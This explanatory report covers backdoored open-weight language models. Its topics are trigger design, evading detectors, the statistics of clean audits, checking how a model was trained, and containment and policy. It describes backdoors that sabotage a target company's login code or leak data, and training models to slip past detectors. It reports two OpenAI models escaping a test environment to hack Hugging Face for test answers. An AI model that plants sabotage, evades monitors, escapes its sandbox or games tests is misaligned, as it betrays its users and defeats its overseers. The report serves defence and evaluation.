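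Rounding the weights would probably destroy Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor. It works because the weights in each row of the first layer nearly cancel out when the secret pattern determines their signs. In their small tests, the remainder was around a billionth or less. Rounding such weights to 8 bits typically changes each one by several thousandths, and the changes wouldn't cancel, so the remainder would become millions of times larger. This is an estimate from the sizes they report, not an experimental result. A backdoor that checks a signature might survive rounding better, because its yes-or-no steps don't need very precise weights.

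### Could the trigger reach its target?

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a hypothetical attack in which the attacker emails the trigger to a company whose agents read its mail. A signature looks like a long random string, and software projects already contain many of those, so an employee might not notice it.

In the proofs, the key holder can generally edit the whole input, which is realistic for a loan application. An agent's input also includes the operator's instructions and the user's request, which an outsider usually can't see or change, so a backdoor would have to work despite that text.

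Cryptographic protection also requires a trigger that testers can't guess, which rules out the one in Halden's backdoor, the company's name. That name is convenient for an attacker because it turns up in ordinary work. A valid signature is impossible to guess, so it will never appear in Halden's files unless the attacker plants it. An attacker can make a trigger harder to guess by combining several ordinary details, but each added detail makes the trigger less likely to appear without the attacker's help.

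### Worst cases and laboratory cases

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. This is a good argument for precautions that don't depend on detecting backdoors. The theorems show that a sufficiently careful attacker can build an undetectable backdoor in certain models, but not that every attacker will, or that common ways of planting backdoors leave no trace. Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorizing poisoned examples, and no theorem shows that they must stop doing so.

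Evading one detector is also much easier than making a backdoor undetectable. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to evade the weight-reading method, the method no longer identified the trigger. But in all eight, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined. Combining the same measurements differently might have revealed it, although an attacker could then train against that approach too.

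Detecting backdoors in the laboratory doesn't show that scanners can detect real ones. A scanner's success rate depends partly on how researchers planted the test backdoors, and nobody has a collection of backdoors planted by intelligence agencies to test it on. If a developer made sure that its model passed every published detector before release, any backdoor in it would be one that those detectors miss, even if they caught every backdoor in researchers' models.

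## How much should a clean audit lower suspicion?

A clean scan should lower suspicion, but by less than one might expect. Simple probability gives a rough estimate of how much. The calculations below apply standard formulas to published figures and some invented ones. None of these calculations comes from the studies named here.

### What 1,000 good answers rule out

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 prompts and finds nothing wrong with any of the answers. The true rate of bad answers could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no bad answers in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

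*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model gives no bad answers in 1,000 trials, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it gives bad answers to fewer than 0.3% of prompts like those in the test. This limit comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials.

An outside evaluator's 0.3% bound is correct only for prompts like those in the test. Halden Freight's name appears in nearly all of the company's own prompts but in almost none of the evaluator's. If the name triggers a backdoor, the model could sabotage every login function Halden requests and the evaluator's bound would still be correct.

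Rare triggers are a problem even when they aren't aimed at a specific target. If a trigger appears in one prompt in ten million, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.01% chance of including it, and an evaluator would need about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance. Airbnb reports 80,000 exchanges a day for its customized Qwen models, and at that volume the trigger would turn up about once every four months.

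### From a clean scan to a degree of belief

A scanner that looks for signs of a backdoor doesn't have to wait for the trigger to turn up. Bayes' rule shows how far a clean scan should lower suspicion:

P(backdoor | clean scan) = *pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*]

Here *p* is the suspicion before the scan, *m* is the share of backdoored models the scanner misses, and *s* is the share of clean models it passes.

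A prior suspicion of 5% is like picking a model at random from 1,000, of which 50 have backdoors. Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models in its main test and flagged none of the clean ones. At those rates, it would miss about six of the 50 and pass all 950 clean models. About six of the 956 models that passed would have backdoors, so a clean result would lower suspicion from 5% to about 0.6%.

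Now suppose the scanner catches only 10% of the backdoors that a capable adversary would build. It misses 45 of the 50, so a clean result lowers suspicion only to about 4.5%, and the evaluator has learned almost nothing from the scan.

| Suspicion before the scan | After, if it catches 88% | After, if it catches 50% | After, if it catches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
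| 20% | 3.0% | 11% | 18% |

The 5% is invented, and nobody has a good way to replace it with a measured figure. The rule of three would apply to the many released models with no documented backdoor only if each had gone through a test that would have found one.

A scanner's false alarm rate has little effect on how much a clean scan should lower suspicion. Even if Microsoft's scanner flagged 25% of clean models, roughly the highest rate consistent with its small test, a clean scan would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor from 5% to about 0.8%. But a flagged model would have only about a 16% chance of having a backdoor, so the evaluator would need to investigate before accusing anyone.

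### The catch rate that nobody has measured

For someone worried about a state or a skilled developer, the relevant catch rate is the one against backdoors such an adversary would build. A scanner would have to catch at least 81% of those for a clean result to lower suspicion from 5% to below 1%. Nobody has measured this rate for any detector, and the 10% above is only a guess.

Catch rates can drop even when no one is trying to evade the detector. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran two rival detectors on their own backdoored models, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. One of them, ICLScan, tests how readily a model learns a second, dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt. It caught about a third of the models, even when the team gave it the exact payload. The team had an interest in its own scanner outperforming the others, but its models had an ordinary backdoor,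 not one designed to defeat ICLScan.

A clean scan also changes which kind of backdoor is more likely. Suppose the 5% consists of a 4% chance of a crude backdoor, which the scanner catches 88% of the time, and a 1% chance of a sophisticated one, which it catches 10% of the time. After a clean scan, the total probability of a backdoor is about 1.4%, and the sophisticated kind accounts for nearly two-thirds of that. The scan is still useful to a company that mainly fears tampering by a stranger who uploaded a modified copy, but much less useful to a defense ministry.

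### Adding more tests

The benefit of running several detectors depends on how much their misses overlap. If three detectors each catch 88% of backdoors and their misses are independent, only about one backdoor in 550 gets past all three, and three clean scans lower suspicion from 5% to about 0.01%. If all three miss the same backdoors, the second and third scans add nothing, and suspicion stays at the 0.6% reached after the first.

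Real detectors' failures are probably partly correlated. Detectors are more likely to fail together if they rely on the same weakness, such as a model's tendency to memorize poisoned examples. A developer can also deliberately make them fail together by training a backdoored model until it passes all of them. Clean results from ten published tools may therefore provide little more assurance than a clean result from one.

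Combining methods that work differently can make a backdoor easier to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, University of Bonn researchers drew 512 text samples from their Harry Potter model, and only one was useful, a question about the title of the fourth book. When they ranked the samples by how much the model's activations differed from those of its clean imitation, that question came second. The first and third were meaningless numbers and arithmetic. An evaluator reading only the top three would have found a lead that was easy to miss among all 512, although this result covers only one backdoor in one model.

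### Testing detectors against people who know them

The missing catch rate can be measured, at least roughly. A red team (people paid to attack a system to test it) could study a detector's code and build backdoors to get past it.

Few detectors have been tested against anything like this. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a detector for adapters, small add-on files that modify a model. The paper assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and leaves open the problem of defending against one who does.

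*SpecGuard* (2026) builds a detector from a technique some companies use to speed up large models. A small "draft" model guesses the next tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. The detector looks for prompts on which the large model rejects unusually many guesses. The paper also tests attacks designed to evade the detector. Training a backdoored model to stay close to normal behavior when triggered made the backdoor harder to detect, but the backdoor's success rate collapsed. Another attack trained the backdoored model directly against the draft model. At one setting, the backdoor remained fully effective, and the detector still scored a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one 92% of the time.

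That is encouraging because it suggests that hiding a backdoor can have drawbacks for an attacker. But the same team built the detector and designed the attacks on it, and an independent team competing for a prize might evade it more often. SpecGuard also looks for triggered prompts while a model is in use, so we can't use a good result for it to estimate how often a scan before use would catch a backdoor.

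A fair contest could copy the format of IARPA's TrojAI program, with sealed detectors and hidden models, and give the attackers the detectors in advance. By the rule of three, a detector that caught all 30 red-team backdoors could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. The result would also be weak evidence of how well the detector works against attackers more skilled than the red team.

### Checking how a model was made

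All of this testing is a substitute for seeing how the model was trained. The alternative is to let outsiders check the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the term "proof-of-training-data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a set of weights.

The idea grew out of *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which aimed to let a developer prove that it had done the computing work needed to train a model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) adapts that method to show that a developer used no data other than what it declared:

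1. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the weights, along with a record of which data it used between them.
2. The outsider picks a snapshot and repeats the training from there, using the recorded data.
3. If the result differs too much from the developer's next snapshot, the outsider rejects the record.

If a developer secretly added the Halden examples, its records would be false for at least one stretch of training. But the outsider has to repeat that stretch to notice. If the records are false for ten of 1,000 stretches and the outsider repeats 30 chosen at random, the chance that those 30 include a false one is only about 26%. Even then, a few added examples might change the weights so little that the difference looks like rounding error.

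Choi and colleagues add two checks. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in training. This would make it much harder to hide a backdoor in the random numbers, which some of the undetectability proofs depend on. The second check relies on a model briefly doing better on examples it has just seen. If the developer claims to have trained on some data but the next snapshot does no better on it, the claim is probably false. These checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

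Reproducible training would make the comparison exact. If the same data, code and seed always produce identical weights, any discrepancy shows that the record is wrong. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) relies on this. The developer hashes each piece of the record, producing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the piece. It then combines the hashes into one and signs it, so it can't change the record later without detection. But large training runs are hard to reproduce exactly, because many chips work in parallel and small differences in the order of additions change the rounding.

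Developers may not want to show anyone their data or snapshots, for commercial reasons. A Chinese lab that US agencies accuse of copying American models has another reason. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes instead giving outsiders only hashes, and running the checks on a computer cluster that can't communicate with the outside world or keep any data.

**Zero-knowledge proofs**, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that reveal nothing else, would go further still. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer proves that a particular dataset produced the weights, and auditors can later request calculations on that hidden dataset. An auditor could, for example, ask how many training files contain Halden's name. Researchers are only beginning to prototype such proofs. Casper and colleagues think they require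 too much computation to be practical for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data, and expect such methods to be useful only in niche applications even if they come to need less.

Even a perfect proof would show only which data went in. Someone would still have to find the harmful examples among trillions of tokens.

**Signed provenance** is the most practical of these measures but provides the least assurance. A digital signature on the weights protects against tampering with a copy of Qwen by a third party, but not against a backdoor planted by Alibaba itself. A buyer could also use the signature to check whether an audit covered the exact file they are using. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that trust should attach to one exact file with a reproducible history, and that testing a model in a chat window can't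 certify it inside a different agent.

| Measure | Does it need the developer? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable training records | Yes, from the start of training | Whether the recorded data is harmless |
| Reproducible training | Yes, and someone to pay for a second run | Whether the recorded data is harmless |
| Signed provenance | Yes, but anyone who modifies a model can sign their own version | What the original weights do |
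| Detectors tested by red teams | No | Whether a better attacker could evade them |

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of any technique for tracing a model's origins or proving how it was trained. The ten included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5, as well as models from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Not mentioning such techniques is therefore hardly evidence against a Chinese lab.

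### Britain's Huawei center

Britain spent a decade examining telecom equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, with far more access than anyone outside Alibaba has to Qwen's training. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in 2010. Huawei owned the center and gave it source code, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the technical work. The center's staff of about 40 needed the same clearance as intelligence service staff. An oversight board reported to the government each year, and the accountants Ernst & Young checked the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

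The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated," but the board's report on 2017–18 gave "only limited assurance" of this.

One reason was that the center couldn't always show that the source code it read was the code in the equipment. Of four products it studied in depth, only one could be rebuilt from source to match the version Huawei shipped, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Over the next year or so, the center matched eight builds. But Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, as the board noted in its *Annual Report 2020*, and the center had to analyze each one.

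The other reason for the board's limited assurance was poor engineering. The center completed 42 product evaluations in 2019 and reported many more vulnerabilities than the year before. While fixing one critical set, Huawei introduced another major flaw. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state was behind the defects. The board limited its assurance because there were so many of them and because it had no confidence that Huawei would stop producing them.

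The verdict shows that skilled people with source code, a cooperative supplier and years to work may still decline to vouch for a product, but it isn't evidence that the center missed a backdoor. Someone auditing Qwen has neither source code nor a cooperative supplier. However, everyone who downloads a given release gets the same file, so evaluators around the world can build on each other's work. The center couldn't build on other countries' work because it had no evidence that they used the same versions.

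After ten years of this work, the board's *Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020. In July 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying some Huawei products, though it had not announced a backdoor. New US sanctions were forcing Huawei to redesign its equipment without American components, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance about the result.

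## How do organizations limit the damage an untrusted model could do?

A company that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the harm one could do. It can restrict what the model can reach and check the model's work before anyone relies on it. The companies that have described their use of Chinese models talk mostly about restricting access.

### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

Airbnb runs its customized Qwen models on a US provider's servers, which keeps guests' messages away from Alibaba. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in May 2026 that Chinese companies "don't have access to any data," as Lung reports in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*. A support model still has to read guests' messages to answer them, so Chesky's further claim that an open-source model has no access to data can't be literally true. Airbnb also doesn't rely on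 Qwen alone, since its support agent combines 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune (2025).

The location of a model's servers matters for the privacy of customers' data but has no effect on the code the model writes. Anysphere states on Cursor's security page that none of its infrastructure is in China. Fireworks, an American company that runs models for other businesses, hosts Cursor's custom models. In the Cursor forum thread *Composer 1 LLM security*, a user named Shawn asked whether a model derived from a Chinese one might write compromised code. The reply began by saying that the servers were in the US, Canada and Iceland.

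DoorDash's automated code reviewer sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026). On DoorDash's own benchmark, DashBench, this pair did better than the American models it replaced and cost less. DashBench replays old code changes and checks whether the reviewer points out real problems, according to DoorDash's engineering site.

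DashBench is designed to measure quality, but it could also help detect some backdoors. It uses old changes to DoorDash's own code, which probably contain the company's name and other details that a model could use to identify it. A model reviewer trained to overlook a certain flaw in DoorDash's code would lose points if the flaw appeared in those changes and someone had marked it as a problem.

The House committees asked Anysphere and Airbnb whether they had checked their models' weights for backdoors and, if not, why. IANS and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) both describe what Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees about hosting, use and costs. Neither mentions a backdoor test, but that is only weak evidence that the companies didn't run one.

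### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their tests. Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with American models, but the models' guardrails blocked the attack commands it submitted because the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead (Sherman, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, 2026). In CAISI's tests that month, GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose, which may explain why it worked for Hugging Face.

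Investigating an attack suits an untrusted model fairly well, because investigators can check its explanation of a command against their own records, and it doesn't need permission to change anything. But the attacker wrote much of what the model reads. Someone who knew of a trigger in GLM-5.2 could hide it among their commands, and the model might then describe the attack as harmless. That wasn't a realistic worry when the attackers were OpenAI's models, but it would be if a company suspected Chinese state hackers.

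### Hosting the weights at home

Local or domestic hosting stops the developer from collecting prompts. It doesn't change the weights, so any backdoor in them still works.

Hosting a large model is expensive, so many companies rent access through a cloud provider. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at 8 bits each take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, about as much as 20 Nvidia H200 chips hold. Tolomia (2026) notes in *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain* that Chinese models reach American businesses through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, among others. The provider loads a copy of the weights onto its own machines, and customers send their requests there instead of to China.

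Microsoft treats DeepSeek's model weights differently from DeepSeek's app. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that employees weren't allowed to use the app, although Microsoft's cloud offered DeepSeek's R1 model. Smith said Microsoft had changed the model to remove harmful side effects, but he didn't say what it had changed.

For an agent, where the tool calls run matters more than where the weights run. Cursor's custom models run on Fireworks' servers, but the commands they write can run on a programmer's computer. If Halden Freight used Composer 2, the American servers wouldn't stop a command on a Halden laptop from uploading a password file anywhere in the world, so Halden would have to restrict the laptop itself.

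### Restricting files, networks and tools

**Blocked connections** stop an agent from sending data directly to an attacker. The company lists the addresses the agent may contact, and a firewall blocks and records everything else. Cohere noticed Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing through such a record. The main drawback is inconvenience. Coding agents regularly need software packages and documentation, so the company has to keep internal copies or constantly approve new addresses. An agent can still send data out through any approved site that accepts uploads, such as a code-sharing site.

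Some users run models on networks with no outside connection. IANS describes a Chinese military project that called for installing models from four domestic developers on an isolated network. The isolation was probably meant to protect military data, and doesn't necessarily mean that the army distrusts the models.

**Safe files and fixed versions** prevent tampering after the company has chosen a model. Using only safetensors files and leaving custom code switched off keeps malware out. The company also records a hash of each file and refuses to load a file that doesn't match. These steps take little effort, but improvements no longer arrive automatically and the company has to test each new version. They don't protect against a backdoor in the original release.

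**Narrow permissions** limit what a triggered agent can do. Halden could give its support assistant tools that look up only the current customer's shipments and send email only to the address on that customer's account. The backdoor in Kaplan's demonstration, which emailed a drug company's data to a stranger, would fail because the email tool would reject the stranger's address. However, someone has to build and maintain these tools, and the restrictions make the assistant less flexible.

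Coding agents are harder to restrict because a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything. The usual precaution is to run the agent on a temporary virtual machine that holds only the files it needs and no real passwords or keys. On such a machine, the agents that Zhan and colleagues trained to upload a file of keys would have had no real keys to upload.

**Approval** requires a person or another program to accept the model's request before it is carried out. Fortune reports that Airbnb's support agent shows guests buttons and links for changing or canceling a reservation, which leaves the last step to the guest. This works well because guests know what they asked for and see one button at a time, but a programmer who has to approve hundreds of commands a day will soon stop reading them.

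An automatic monitor helps check large numbers of tool calls. The monitor in SilentCall caught every planted upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. A company could let an agent read project files freely and require human approval only for actions that send, delete or pay for something.

### Checking the code

**Security review** is the main defense against sabotaged code. Halden could write an automatic test that logs in, waits until the session should have expired, and tries to use it again. The test fails if the session still works. It would catch the missing expiry check whichever model wrote the code, and whether or not anyone planted the flaw, but somebody has to think of the test first. Ready-made scanners take much less work, but the one Hirundo tried missed nearly every app that Hirundo's attacks broke into.

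Models write code faster than security specialists can read it, so reviewing everything thoroughly would use up much of the time saved. A company can focus its review on the code that handles logins, payments and access to data. The review should include code from American models, because they also leave out security checks.

A second model can check the code the first one writes for flaws. It should come from a different developer, and the company needs to confirm that it isn't built on the first model's weights. Composer 2 would be a poor check on Kimi K2.5 because it is Kimi K2.5 with further training.

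Copying between developers can make a second model less useful as a check. In a letter to DoorDash, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and its partner committee cite a White House official's statement that Moonshot used Anthropic's Fable in developing Kimi K3. ComplexDiscovery notes that Moonshot has denied such claims through Chinese media. If the official is right, K3 may have learned some of Fable's blind spots, and the two could overlook the same mistakes. A backdoor planted by Moonshot wouldn't have reached Fable through this copying, which would have gone from Fable to K3. Running a second model also costs money, which matters to companies that chose a Chinese model because it was cheap.

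**Hiding the customer's identity** keeps a trigger based on it from reaching the model. A program replaces "Halden" with an invented name in each request and restores the real name in the answer. Without the trigger, the model writes the expiry check. This would also help if the weaker code were an accidental side effect of training, since the association depends on the same name.

Hiding an organization's name from the model is easy for a single question but much harder for an agent, which may find the name in folders, web addresses and email signatures. Replacing the name in some places but not others can also break the software. A defense contractor may be recognizable from its work even without its name, and hiding the name doesn't protect against other triggers, such as a date.

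### Knowing which product contains which model

None of these measures helps if a company doesn't know it is using a Chinese model. When Anysphere, which makes Cursor, launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. VentureBeat reports that a developer called Fynn worked this out within hours by intercepting Cursor's traffic and reading the model's internal name, which began with "kimi-k2p5". Anysphere then admitted that it should have disclosed the base model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that, according to an executive, only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2 came from Kimi. That figure is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor can survive a lot of further training.

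Cursor lets customers block particular models. But a customer who had blocked Kimi would probably still have received Composer 2, because its public name didn't show that it was built on Kimi.

An inventory lists every model a company uses, including those inside products it buys, and records each model's version, its source and what it can access. The House committees want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials" for this purpose. An inventory lets a company react quickly when someone finds a planted behavior, though it doesn't stop the behavior itself. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

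Keeping the list up to date takes work and depends on suppliers telling the truth. The list can also miss risky models if a company counts only those it spends a lot on. DoorDash's figure of 25 Chinese model families, for example, includes only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Access is a better guide to risk than spending, because a model that costs $500 and writes login code could do more damage than one that costs $50,000 and describes restaurant dishes.

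### What official guidance recommends

The British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Under the code, organizations should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use. If they choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model, they should record why, assess the risk and add safeguards.

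In May 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. They recommended using hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering, and being cautious about models whose developers offer no assurances about their training data. That advice would apply to many open-weight models, whatever their country of origin, because few developers disclose their training data.

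The House committees' letter to DoorDash deals more directly with Chinese models, though it isn't formal guidance. The committees asked for file hashes, the models' permissions, plans for replacing the models, and the results of tests for insecure code, data leaks and "trigger dependent behavior." For each kind of test DoorDash hadn't run, they asked whether it didn't apply, someone else had run it, another safeguard covered the risk, or the company had accepted the risk. The question is sensible because a company that can't test for a trigger can still explain what would limit the damage.

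### Ban the models or set standards?

Booz Allen wants the US government to ban Chinese models by default from federal systems and critical infrastructure, and wants contractors to remove them from their software development tools. It mainly argues that flawed code becomes very hard to trace once it is part of a finished system, so avoiding the models now would be far cheaper than repairing the damage later. It adds that China already keeps American models out of its government. The House committees recommend a similar ban for federal work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and a ban for high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

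Booz Allen would let private companies use the models for sensitive code under certain conditions, including independent testing and control by contract. Control by contract is hard to get with downloaded weights. Airbnb and DoorDash have no contract with any Chinese developer. An American hosting company can promise to protect their data, but it can't vouch for training it didn't do.

Fedasiuk argued in *War on the Rocks* that a general ban would be unenforceable, because dozens of sites offer the weights and developers have built thousands of other models from them. Fedasiuk would instead require models on American clouds to pass minimum safety tests and require providers to disclose where they process customers' data. An independent body could certify weights, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods. Federal contractors would face a stricter rule against models that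 process data on servers located in adversary countries or accessible to them.

The two positions overlap, since Booz Allen doesn't propose banning all private use and Fedasiuk considers some government bans sensible. They differ most over a defense contractor that runs Qwen on its own American servers, which Fedasiuk's rule about servers would allow and Booz Allen's ban would not. Booz Allen has the better argument here, because keeping data on American servers doesn't prevent sabotaged code. The safety tests Fedasiuk gives as an example measure whether users can talk a model into helping with harmful requests, so they wouldn't find a backdoor. Fedasiuk acknowledges that no certificate could guarantee a model doesn't have one.

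Country of origin is still a crude way to judge a model. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5 scored better than the American model in Booz Allen's own test. Sherman argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face without the tool it needed during an attack. Under such a ban, a power company that might need the same kind of tool would have to get an exception approved in advance, because it couldn't wait for a government decision while an intruder was in its network.

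Lung reports that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, thinks origin should matter less for open-source software because its community would notice if something were wrong. That argument is reasonable for code that people can read, but much weaker for weights.

Banning untrusted models from government systems and critical infrastructure seems justified where a good alternative exists, because the extra expense is small compared with the harm a serious failure could cause. A ban is harder to justify for low-stakes uses, such as a company sorting restaurant photos.

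### Weak code and slanted advice

Containment keeps a model from reaching things it shouldn't, but it does much less to prevent harm in the work the company asked for. If Halden's model leaves out the expiry check, no data leaves the company's systems and no tool call looks strange. Halden then installs the software itself or sells it to customers who never learn which model wrote it.

Review can catch such flaws, but an attacker needs only one to get through. If a model plants 20 different flaws and reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, there is about an 88% chance that they miss at least one. A backdoor that always leaves out the same check is easier to catch, because a single good test would find every copy.

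Slanted output is harder to test because there may be no clear right answer. Suppose Airbnb's staff checked a random 250 of the roughly 250,000 support summaries Qwen writes each day and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 1.2% of the summaries, or 3,000 a day, could still be misleading. After 30 days of checks that found no problems, that limit would fall to about 100 a day. If the model misrepresented only one rare kind of complaint, the samples might never include an example.

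Political slant is the easiest kind to anticipate. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Qwen avoids subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Winnie the Pooh, a nickname critics use for China's president. That probably matters little to a travel company. A slight preference for one cloud supplier or one brand of network equipment would be harder to notice and could influence many purchases. Asking an unrelated model the same question might expose the preference, but two models trained on the same web pages could share it. When the developer or its government has an interest in a decision, it is safer to use the model to gather facts that someone can check and to leave the recommendation to people.
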